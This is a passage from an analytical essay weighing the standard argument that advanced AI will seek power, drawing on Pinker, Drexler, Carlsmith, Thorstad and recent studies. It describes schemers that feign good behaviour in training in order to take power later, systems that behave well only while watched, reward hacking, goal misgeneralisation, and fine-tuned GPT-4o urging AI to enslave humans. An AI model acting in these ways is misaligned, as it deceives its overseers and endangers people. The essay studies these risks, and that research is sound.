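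Häggström's reply is less convincing about machines that people might build. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the paperclip machine couldn't recognise that ecosystems matter more than paperclips and change its goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been something like "make paperclips until something worthier turns up". By this reasoning, no change of goal could count against the claim that final goals are stable. That makes the claim true by definition for a pure maximiser, but leaves open whether training produces pure maximisers.

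Häggström attributes human changes of purpose to confusion about what we want, and he thinks it debatable whether we have final goals at all. A machine that learned from an enormous amount of human writing might be just as confused. Reflection could then change its goals considerably, in ways nobody could predict. This gives Müller and Cannon a reason to doubt that such a machine would pursue one fixed goal forever, but not a reason to expect that it would end up with a safe one.

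### Whether machines can simply get smarter

A different objection is that intelligence, in either sense, isn't something a machine can have more and more of. The psychologist Steven Pinker has made this objection for years. On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged him to a debate on AI. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and set out his arguments in writing.

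In a passage that Alexander quotes, Pinker complains that people who predict disaster treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" and extrapolate it from animals to dull humans, then to smart humans, and finally to an all-knowing machine. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He also makes a separate objection, that the disaster scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, Hanania suggests that people may imagine a single scale running across species and on to machines partly because psychologists have had to defend the idea of general intelligence in humans against some ridiculous attacks.

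Alexander replied that he needs nothing so elaborate, because GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the models will overtake people. He also reviewed past predictions. He and Pinker had been on opposite sides of an email discussion in 2022. Aaronson recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that Pinker's side was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders and the other side by its abilities. For example, GPT-3 couldn't say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then one more, though GPT-4 later could. In 2023 Pinker noted that the models of the day couldn't work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. By the autumn of 2026 OpenAI was claiming that an unreleased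 model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how liquids and gases flow. Pinker has since admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家.

Alexander compares Pinker's objection to a 2017 joke paper, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which argued that no machine could be larger than a human because size has many dimensions. A snake, for example, can be many feet long but only a few inches high. But a cruise ship is still bigger than a person. The comparison works because a vague term can still have clear cases, and "more intelligent" may be such a term.

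The step from "more intelligent than the last model" to "more intelligent than people" is harder to justify. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus, objects to a well-known forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, which compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. This list ranks the models, but it would support an extrapolation only if the steps between them were distances on a single scale, and the essay argues that nobody has shown this. A ranking alone isn't enough because a series can keep rising without ever passing a given point, just as the
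series 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, with each gap half the one before, never reaches 2.

Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but replies that nobody has a compelling argument for putting the ceiling in any particular place, including just below human ability. His point is fair, and it is a good reason to expect the next models to be better. It is a weaker reason to expect that every ability will pass the human level.

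Pinker answered at much greater length in November. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) gives Pinker a point for "calling intelligence a mechanism, not an elixir" and asks what Alexander's machine is supposed to be smarter at.

### What a common factor shows

Alexander's answer to that question is nearly everything at once. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call this common factor g, the basis of IQ tests. Alexander says that researchers have found something similar in rats and primates, and in comparisons between species. For AI, he cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who he says found that a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variance in models' scores on tests ranging from grammar and trivia to software engineering.

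To see what such a figure means, suppose many models take ten tests marked on a comparable scale, and an analyst finds the weighted total of the ten scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between models. If the tests were unrelated, this total would capture only a tenth of those differences. If every pair of tests had a correlation of about 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement, it would capture 80 per cent. A model that did well on trivia would then very probably do well on software engineering too.

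If Alexander reports the figure correctly, it is strong evidence against the idea that each AI ability develops separately. His other evidence, the Epoch Capabilities Index, is weaker. The index, which Alexander likens to an IQ score, combines each model's results on many tests into one number. This is useful for tracking progress, but the index would produce a single number even if abilities were only loosely connected.

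A common factor also doesn't have to be a single faculty. Among primary-school children, those with bigger feet read better, because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Similarly, later AI models tend to be larger and to have more training data, and Alexander thinks intelligence in AI depends on both. Abilities could therefore rise together because they share a cause. This is compatible with Pinker's view of minds as mechanisms: a bigger toolbox is better for most jobs, though each tool is still good for only a few. Alexander can accept this too, since his argument depends on the abilities rising together and not much on why they do. But if developers began to put most of their effort into one ability, such as mathematics, the others might stop rising with it.

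The correlations compare models with one another, so the best model of 2026 could lead the rest on every test and still be worse than people at some of them. Alexander agrees that today's models are "spiky", better than humans at many things and worse at others, and expects the weaker abilities to catch up in time. Which abilities are weak matters a good deal to the standard argument. A machine that couldn't keep a plan going for months without human help would find it hard to take power, even if it beat everyone at mathematics, whereas being bad at poetry wouldn't make it any safer.

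Alexander also claims that the models with the best scores are better at "situational awareness, agency, executive function, and long time horizons". If he is right, the common factor supports part of the agency step as well as the capability step, since an agent needs those skills. But a model may use these skills only when somebody gives it a task. To find out whether a desire for power increases with them, researchers would have to measure whether more capable models try more often to get money, access or computing capacity that their task doesn't require. The 80 per cent figure is compatible with their doing so more, less or equally often.

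## Whether greater capability brings goals of its own

In the standard argument, a very capable machine is dangerous only if it acts on goals. Many critics accept that machines may come to outperform people at nearly everything, but reject the argument because they deny that such machines would want anything.

### Evolved drives and assigned tasks

Pinker thinks people expect intelligent machines to be domineering because the only highly intelligent creatures they know are human. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argued that human brains combine reasoning with a desire to beat rivals and accumulate resources because they evolved by natural selection, which is competitive. In his view, reasoning doesn't require that desire, so engineers don't need to build it into a machine that reasons.

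Drexler explains why ordinary AI development would leave such drives out. In *The Resource Frame*, an essay he revised in January 2026, he calls the habit of picturing AI as an organism the "creature frame". An animal that dies leaves no further descendants, so self-preservation underlies all its other abilities. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, or parameters, to improve its performance on tasks, and nobody scores the model on whether it survives. Drexler finds a closer parallel in dairy cattle, which give far more milk than their wild ancestors did but need people to look after them.

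The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, adds that "goal" has two meanings. It can mean the drives of an evolved creature, which persist in every situation and belong to a self that the creature tries to preserve, or it can mean a program's narrow target, which depends on the context. If nobody asks a language model anything, Boudry writes, it will "just sit there impassively until the end of time". He likewise thinks that language models in use only appear to deceive, because they gain nothing from misleading people, whereas a moth whose wing pattern fools a bird is more likely to spread its genes.

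The distinction is real, but the bird loses its meal regardless of what the genes gain. The standard argument doesn't need evolved drives. Omohundro's robot resisted being unplugged so that it could keep playing chess, and it didn't have to value survival for its own sake to do so. Pinker, Drexler and Boudry give good reasons to think that machines won't inherit an animal's urges, but they still have to show that machines won't act in similar ways as a means to completing their tasks. Drexler recognises this. He accepts that Bostrom's convergent goals apply to any system that acts on a final goal, and objects only that people forget this condition.

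Drexler and Boudry both allow for exceptions. Language models learn from text by people who wanted to live, get rich and win, and Drexler expects the models to imitate those people in some contexts. He calls this "contingent agency", a term he also uses for agency that results from reinforcement learning or a particular design, and he thinks it is easier for developers to correct than a basic drive. Boudry says that programs copying themselves in the wild could evolve real drives after millions of rounds of selection, and he supports a ban on releasing such programs.

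### Intelligence as a service

Drexler's best example of great ability without agency, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), is an imagined program that translates books better than any human. It would need to know chemistry to translate a chemistry textbook, and a great deal about human motives to translate a novel. Yet it would only take in one string of characters and put out another. Yudkowsky and Soares may be right that a very good predictor has to steer its own thinking, but directing its thinking about a difficult paragraph is very different from trying to control events in the world.

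He expects advanced AI to be a large collection of such services, including some that develop new ones. AI could then improve very fast without any single machine trying to improve itself. He also thinks that people confuse two kinds of intelligence. We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because he can solve hard problems, even if he never learns anything again. In machine learning, the ability to solve problems can be separated from learning, since developers can train a system and then use it without further training.

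Drexler's proposal includes agents, such as self-driving cars, which make plans and act on them. But he expects most agents to have limited tasks, time and resources. For larger projects, he suggests that some models draft plans, people choose between them, other models carry out the parts, and still others check the results. He thinks powerful people will prefer this arrangement. A general planning a campaign, for example, would want to see several options with different trade-offs between military effect, civilian deaths and foreign opinion, rather than have a machine guess which he preferred.

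Drexler argues that the burden of proof falls on his opponents, who must show that every sufficiently capable system becomes a dangerous agent, while he has to show only that some designs don't. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence entails agency. But the standard argument is about what happens by default, so a safe design helps only if people use it instead of dangerous ones.

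### The money pump

Some defenders of the standard argument think that capability brings goals even without evolution, because capable agents have to be consistent. Suppose an agent prefers a fig to an apple, a pear to a fig, and an apple to a pear. If it starts with an apple, it will pay 1 dollar to swap the apple for a fig, another dollar to swap the fig for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. It then has an apple again but is 3 dollars poorer, and the same trades can be repeated. Philosophers call this a money pump.

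According to this argument, an agent is safe from this pump and others like it only if its preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If they are transitive, an agent that prefers pears to figs and figs to apples also prefers pears to apples. With some further conditions about gambles, the expected utility theorem applies, so capable agents should behave as if maximising expected utility.

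Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2018 that the conclusion has almost no content, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a utility function could assign 1 to the history of the world in which a robot only twitches, exactly as it does, and 0 to every other history. The twitching robot maximises this function perfectly. The fact that a machine maximises a utility function therefore doesn't imply that it will seek power.

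A defender can answer that the utility function has to be about things like fruit and dollars, and that the argument was never meant to cover histories of twitching. With that restriction, the argument does rule out some behaviour. But it now assumes that the machine cares about what happens to its fruit and dollars, since a machine that doesn't mind losing 3 dollars has lost nothing by its own standard. That assumption is close to what the argument was meant to prove.

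An agent that does mind could also protect its money without becoming consistent. It might never meet a trader who knows its preferences, or it might remember at the third trade that it used to own the apple, and refuse. Adam Bales, lead author of the review of arguments for catastrophe, argued in 2023 that avoiding exploitation does not imply maximising expected utility, though he thought the way this inference fails was useful for working out how to model advanced AI.

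### Whether models have consistent preferences

Training may still produce consistent preferences for some other reason. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such preferences in 23 language models. They used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two at a time and asked which it preferred, "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders, then checked sets of three outcomes for circular preferences like the one in the fruit example.

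A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of these sets, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. The largest models did so in less than 1 per cent. Preferences became more consistent as models became more capable, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in the models.

The models were strikingly consistent, but they had to choose one option in each comparison. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, point out that a model with no preference between two countries still has to name one, and may rely on weak associations with the names. When other researchers added a neutral option to comparisons of this kind, GPT-4o chose it every time. A person who always picked the more familiar name would also be consistent, even though she might not care about any of the countries.

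Harder tests reveal more inconsistency. For *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven graded versions of an outcome. Claude Opus 4.6 ordered the versions correctly in 98.2 per cent of direct comparisons. If its preferences were consistent, it should also favour each version more than the one below when comparing them with something else. But when it compared the versions with separate statements, its preference rose at every step in only 80.1 per cent of cases.

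Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether such preferences affect what models do. They worked out a ranking for each of seven models from some of its choices, and the rankings correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the remaining choices. But according to Graham and colleagues' summary of the finding, a model's stated preferences don't predict its behaviour on real tasks. This matters more to the agency step than the cycles do, because a ranking becomes a goal only when it guides action.

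### Long tasks and wanting

In 2023 Soares claimed that being able to do long tasks and wanting things, in the behavioural sense, are more or less the same ability. Suppose a company asks an AI system to organise a conference for 400 people in eight months' time. The hotel floods, the main speaker breaks her leg, and a sponsor pulls out. Nobody could have listed all this beforehand, so a system that follows a fixed plan will fail. To succeed, the system has to notice each time events push it off course and find new actions that lead back to the conference, which means it behaves as if it wants the conference to happen.

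Unlike the money pump argument, this one starts from an outcome in the world. It also explains why the length of a task matters. A translator can finish a sentence before anything goes wrong, but a system that works for eight months has to deal with surprises.

Soares's argument supports persistence within a task, but it doesn't show that a system will carry a goal of its own from one task to the next. The conference is the company's goal, and the system may stop pursuing it once the event is over. Similarly, a removal firm will find its way round a closed road and a broken lift to deliver a piano, but the next day it delivers somebody else's wardrobe and has no further goal involving pianos.

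Soares could reply that a system can cause trouble even if someone else chose its goal. For eight months, the system has the same reason to stay switched on as Russell's coffee robot, and a reason to get a bigger budget. That is right, so Drexler's limits on time and resources reduce the problem but don't remove it.

Present systems seem only partly able to keep pursuing a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that an agent performed well when researchers changed its surroundings without making the task harder, and that it handled tasks requiring intermediate goals. But irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected its behaviour.

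### A wrong goal or a hot mess

Distractions like these suggest another objection to the agency step, which is that capable machines might fail too erratically for any goal to explain their failures. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, proposed that more intelligent things are generally less coherent. He had five people rank 60 animals, humans, institutions and AI models by intelligence, and six others rank them by coherence. The second group tended to give lower coherence rankings to the things the first group ranked as more intelligent. These rankings measure little beyond the impressions of eleven people.

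Sohl-Dickstein then helped to test the idea on AI systems in *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which divided models' errors into bias and variance. A kitchen scale that always reads 20 grams too heavy has bias, while one that reads 20 grams too heavy and then 20 grams too light has variance. A machine that competently pursued the wrong goal should keep missing in the same direction, like the first scale. The researchers therefore measured the share of a model's total error that came from variance, which they called "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always errs in the same way, and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

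Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models the same problems at least 30 times each. The problems included science questions, bugs in real software, and questions about topics such as being disconnected. In an example they chose because it was extreme, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about disconnection on almost every attempt.

The clearest result was that variance made up a larger share of errors when the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder problems take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same problem. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were less consistent.

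The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions and, if anything, less consistent errors on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained tiny models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias (the consistent part of their error) fell faster than variance (the inconsistent part).

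Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They found that averaging several answers to a question made errors more consistent. But an agent acting in the world often can't average several attempts, because it can't undo the first one.

That conclusion depends heavily on how they measured incoherence. For software bugs, they scored whether a program passed each of several tests. Suppose a model passes one test in 27 of 30 attempts. Its average error is 0.1. Its average result is 0.9, which is 0.1 short of perfect, and squaring that shortfall gives a bias of 0.01. The other 0.09 of the error is variance, so the model's error-incoherence is 90 per cent. A much worse model that passes in only 3 of 30 attempts has an error-incoherence of 10 per cent. For a single test, the measure equals the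 pass rate, so a model that almost never fails will look almost completely incoherent.

The LessWrong user RobertM made a similar complaint in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He noted that a broken model that gave the same answer to every question would count as extremely coherent, and that a machine able to dominate humanity could count as less coherent than humans. He also thought most of the experiments showed coherence staying the same or improving as models grew. One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had misled readers and that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. Another defended the measure, arguing that developers work to reduce a model's total error, so it is worth asking which kind of error remains, and that a scheming machine would show up as biased.

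A scheming machine would make consistent errors only on questions it had a reason to answer wrongly, and it has no obvious reason to fail a chemistry exam. Hägele and colleagues also say they don't think their tasks rewarded the wrong thing, and that where training does, bias, or consistent error, could come to dominate. The study therefore neither strengthens nor weakens Russell's worry about badly chosen objectives.

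The problem with pass rates doesn't undermine the finding about length, since the longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate. But *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* suggests another possible explanation, which is that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the available answers look plausible than a short one can. In that case, the pattern might come from the questions, and we could learn little about the models from it.

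The October 2026 study by Graham and colleagues points the other way. They wrote 175 questions on which a consistent speaker should have one position, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, or what the model would do if it found a way to copy itself onto servers outside its developers' control. They asked each model every question 20 times, and a second model sorted the answers into positions that no single speaker could sincerely hold together. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, so they rarely contradicted themselves. A version of GPT-4.1 that researchers had trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4 and gave five incompatible accounts of who it was.

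Graham and colleagues also reanalysed the data from *The Hot Mess of AI* and report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend. They admit that their own test is easy to pass and that developers train models to give good answers to many of its questions. A model that always advises against drunk driving is consistent, but this is no evidence that it has a goal of its own. They also did not test agents doing long jobs, where Hägele and colleagues found the most variance.

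Neither study settles how dangerous a capable system would be, because a system can do great harm without being very coherent. A commenter on RobertM's post thought that Google was probably less coherent than it had been with ten employees, yet it is certainly far more powerful now. Incoherence makes it less likely that thousands of copies of a machine would work steadily towards the same harmful goal, but it offers less protection if the machine is much more capable than the people trying to stop it.

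### Agents by commercial choice

Even if intelligence doesn't bring agency, companies may add agency because, as Carlsmith argues, customers will pay for it. RobertM notes that the leading AI companies are working hard to build systems that reliably solve very hard problems over long periods. Drexler showed that a superhuman translator needn't be an agent, but a customer who wants someone to run a conference will need more than a translator.

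The best-known measure of progress on long tasks comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Its "50 per cent time horizon" is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. In May 2026 METR added an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

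These figures are less exact than they look. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. It regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length, and it described its June figures as not robust. A model that fails half the time would also be unacceptable in most jobs. For the agency step, the more important limit is that METR sets the tasks. Its figures therefore show that models can pursue a given goal through longer and longer pieces of work, but not whether a model would take up a goal that nobody had given it.

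Soares's argument depends only on the first of these. If a system works alone for two days, staying on and gaining access would help it finish, even if it has no goals beyond that period. Drexler could still be right that companies would do better to divide such work into small pieces and have people approve each one. But every approval takes time, and a customer who is paying for work to continue overnight may not want to get up to approve it.

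## From "any goal is possible" to "a dangerous goal is likely"

A machine that can pursue a goal for days at a time could be very useful if the goal is good. The standard argument therefore needs a reason to expect bad goals, and its defenders often cite the orthogonality thesis. But people use that name for three different claims.

1. Any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal.
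2. High intelligence does not guarantee good goals.
3. Goals are in practice unrelated to intelligence, so a very intelligent machine will probably have bad ones.

Bostrom argued for the first claim, which we call weak orthogonality. The second follows from it. The third, strong orthogonality, doesn't follow from either. The name may lead people to think it does, because statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated".

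Even if a machine's goals are unrelated to its intelligence, we can't conclude that they are probably bad unless we also know that bad goals are common among the machines people actually build. Surgical skill, for example, doesn't prevent a surgeon from being a murderer, but very few surgeons are murderers. If skill and murderousness were entirely unrelated, the best surgeons would be as unlikely to be murderers as the rest.

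Bales and colleagues similarly argue that the risk from AI depends on which goals future systems will actually have, and that human intentions, training methods and technical limits will all narrow the range. Hardly any developers want to wipe out humanity, so the argument must also show that training will often produce dangerous goals even when developers try to avoid them. Yudkowsky and Soares claim this, but they support it mainly by comparing training with evolution. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that this comparison is closer to an extended metaphor than to a testable theory. There is better evidence for two specific ways in which training goes wrong.

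### Rewarding the wrong thing

The program that circled in the boat race is an example of reward misspecification, in which developers reward something that is only roughly what they want. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses Russell's best-known warning about where this could lead, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours the system has read all the medical literature and identified millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because experimenting on everyone is the fastest way to find a cure.

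Real cases are much less dramatic. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a program for seeing few dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, describes a more serious case in American healthcare. Developers trained a system to predict patients' costs and used the predictions to judge how ill the patients were. Hospitals spent less on Black patients because they had worse access to care, so the system rated them healthier than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses.

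Misspecification could get worse as machines improve, because a weak system often can't exploit the difference between the reward and what its designers intended. A pupil who cares only about marks still has to study if she can't break into the school's computer. Once she can, her marks stop measuring what she has learned. Hadshar cites experiments by Pan and colleagues in 2022 in which more capable programs departed further from the intended goal, sometimes suddenly. A reward that had worked for years might fail with the next model.

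Hadshar concluded that the evidence for misspecification was strong but that no known case had been catastrophic. A catastrophic fault would have to be subtle enough that people trusted the system with something important, yet serious enough to do enormous harm once they did. A system that behaved well only while people were checking it could meet both conditions.

### Learning the wrong goal

Even a perfect reward can leave a machine with the wrong goal. Researchers trained a program to open chests with keys. When they moved it somewhere with plenty of keys, it went on collecting them and ignored the chests. If keys are scarce during training, a program that pursues keys behaves almost the same way as one that pursues open chests, so both earn almost the same reward. This is goal misgeneralisation, which also explains the program that hoarded shields. Another program learned to cut down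 trees as fast as it could in an environment with many trees, and then destroyed the forest in a new one.

Defenders of the standard argument expect this problem to grow because more capable systems will face choices that never came up in training. The most worrying is whether to take control from people when the attempt would succeed. Developers can simulate that situation, but a very capable system might recognise the simulation.

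In 2023 Hadshar found that the evidence for goal misgeneralisation was sparse and open to interpretation, and that none of it involved real harm. She suggested that the problem might not affect AI systems much, or that it might appear only once they became more goal-directed. Systems have since become much better at long tasks, so the second explanation is less reassuring now.

### Counting possible goals

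Many goals would lead a machine to behave well in training, but we would want it to have only a few of them. According to the counting argument, training is therefore likely to produce a bad one. Carlsmith has applied this reasoning to "schemers", systems that behave well in training so that they can gain power later. A schemer could want almost anything, since pleasing its trainers for now would help it get what it wants later. A system that values good behavior for its own sake needs much more specific goals. There are therefore more possible schemers than systems of this kind, and Carlsmith thinks this is some reason to expect training to produce a schemer.

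Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same reasoning would show that AI can't learn arithmetic. There are 100 million ways to pair two whole numbers below 10,000, and 19,999 possible sums. Researchers trained a network on 992 of those pairs. A rule that gets all 992 right could still give any of 19,999 answers to each of the other 99,999,008, and nearly all such rules are bad at addition. Yet networks do learn to add pairs they haven't seen. Networks that fail to generalize do exist, and other researchers have deliberately made some that do almost perfectly on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training avoids such networks, even though they are often close to the ones it finds.

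The proportion of possible goals that are dangerous also depends on how we count them. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates this with an old puzzle about the chance that a random line across a circle is longer than a side of the largest equilateral triangle that fits inside. The chance is 1/3 if we join two random points on the edge, 1/2 if we choose a random distance from the centre, and 1/4 if we choose a random midpoint anywhere in the circle. The claim that most goals are bad has the same problem until someone explains how training selects goals. The post adds that only a tiny fraction of the DNA that could produce an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution favours legs.

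Carlsmith answers that counting is reasonable when we know little else. If a town has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian, and we know only that Bob ate out, we should think he quite likely ate Chinese food. Even the forum post grants that counting provides some evidence. But counting matters much less once we learn something about Bob's tastes.

A stronger reply is that the arithmetic example tests only behaviour. A network that hasn't learned to add will get new sums wrong. But a schemer would have the same reason to answer new questions correctly as old ones, at least until it had a chance to take power. Networks' success at generalising therefore shows that training finds useful behaviour, but not which motive lies behind it. Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming arising on its own at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less, which is far more confidence than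 their argument supports. They do show that counting can't justify similar confidence in disaster.

### How bad the goals would have to be

Thorstad accepts that AI systems will be misaligned to some degree, but denies that this is enough for catastrophe. He criticizes what he calls the "argument from misalignment", according to which people will soon deploy many misaligned systems that would pursue certain things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He objects that a machine that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would also be misaligned, but nobody needs to fear it. The argument must therefore concern a much more extreme kind of misalignment.

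He describes two kinds that would be extreme enough. In "catastrophic underweighting", a system cares far less than it should about some forms of human disempowerment. In "rapid swamping", it may care a lot about disempowerment, but some other goal can outweigh it. Suppose a machine counts disempowering humanity as a loss of 1 million points and each theorem it proves as a gain of 1. If taking over would let it prove 2 million more theorems, it has a reason to take over. It would have no such reason if the total value of its theorems were capped at 1,000 points.

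Russell's cancer machine is an example of underweighting, because its instructions mention only a cure and speed. But Thorstad sees no reason to assume that a superintelligence would need such crude instructions, since language models already grasp what people mean. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it suggested sensible research. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed things up, it refused, on the grounds that its purpose was to save lives and reduce suffering. He also argues that systems misgeneralise less as they become more capable and train on a wider range of situations. A program trained on only one game may confuse keys with chests, but a model trained on nearly every area of human knowledge probably won't.

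This is a good answer to the fear that a machine will take our words too literally, but a weaker one to the fear that it will understand us perfectly and do something else. Thorstad's exchange shows what GPT-4o says about a hypothetical case, and models' stated preferences have poorly predicted what they do on real tasks. A better test would change what a model has learned to value while leaving its understanding largely intact. Researchers have come close to running this test on GPT-4o itself.

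### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, gave GPT-4o further training, or fine-tuning, on 6,000 programming tasks, in each of which the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and didn't mention it. They then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with programming. It said that AI should enslave humans, and suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. On a selected set of eight questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 per cent. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

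The fine-tuned model usually still refused openly harmful requests, so it seems to still understand what harm is, but that understanding had less influence on its other answers. This is a problem for Thorstad's use of GPT-4o, because the same model can understand a value and stop acting on it after a fairly small amount of training.

To find out which part of the training was responsible, the researchers also trained models on secure code, and on the same insecure code in cases where the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Neither had this effect. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect depends on the intention the examples imply. They cite other research that found such training strengthens a "toxic persona" inside the model, a pattern of activity that then appears when it answers questions on unrelated subjects. On this view, the model learns to act like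 the sort of character who would hand over insecure code without a warning, and continues to act that way when the subject changes.

These experiments bear directly on what training favours, which counting does not. A model could fit the insecure examples by writing bad code and otherwise behaving well, but its behaviour often changes much more widely. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several training schedules and found no strong case of a model fitting the narrow examples equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere. A blog summary of another study, Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), reports that the broad solution fits the examples better than the narrow one. But this generalisation can also help developers. Betley and colleagues report that a small number of harmless examples, even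 from a different field, noticeably reduced the misalignment.

None of this amounts to a machine with a dangerous long-term goal. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as "diffuse, non-goal-directed", and warn that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. The models also misbehaved after researchers trained them on bad examples, which careful developers would try to avoid.

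Other researchers have found the effect less reliable than the first results suggested. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempt to reproduce it that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 models, mostly among the largest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but traced most of this to differences in the length of the answers. With the lengths evened out, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. That makes the effect look less like a lasting change of character, but also suggests that a model's good behaviour can be quite shallow.

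### Whether newer models hold their values better

Thorstad's optimism has some support if trained values become sturdier as models improve. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the broadest comparison so far, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 sets of harmful or incorrect examples. They then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, on questions outside the subject of the fine-tuning. Their score is the increase in bad behaviour as a share of the largest increase possible. A model that behaves badly 20 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 60 per cent afterwards has risen 40 points out of a possible 80, so it scores 0.5.

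| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

The two most recent models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least. Model size made no clear difference, whereas Betley and colleagues had found more misalignment in more capable models. Training on the insecure code that started this research produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, on average across the eight models, but it increased discrimination on the new ones.

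Two recent models are too few to establish a trend, and the best result, from Qwen3.8-27B, may have a technical explanation. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned each model by adding small adjustable parts to it. In 48 of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers, those parts did not alter the mechanism that carries information from one word to the next, so the training may have had less effect. The researchers also ran each combination of model and examples only once, and they tested only models whose parameters anyone can download, which excludes the leading systems from OpenAI and Anthropic.

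Gemma-4-31B's values held up well on every measure except deception, where it scored 0.425. The scoring method partly explains this result, because between 46 and 70 per cent of the models' answers to the deception questions counted as deceptive even before fine-tuning, which left less room for an increase. But of all the failures measured, deception would make the others hardest for developers to notice.

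## From "power is useful" to "the system will seek power"

A system that has learned the wrong goal may do little harm if it pursues that goal by ordinary means. The standard argument therefore needs its fourth step, which is that power helps with nearly any goal, so the system will seek power. Thorstad thinks this inference leaves a lot unstated, and he distinguishes three claims, from weakest to strongest.

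1. Goal Realization: some things, such as money and power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

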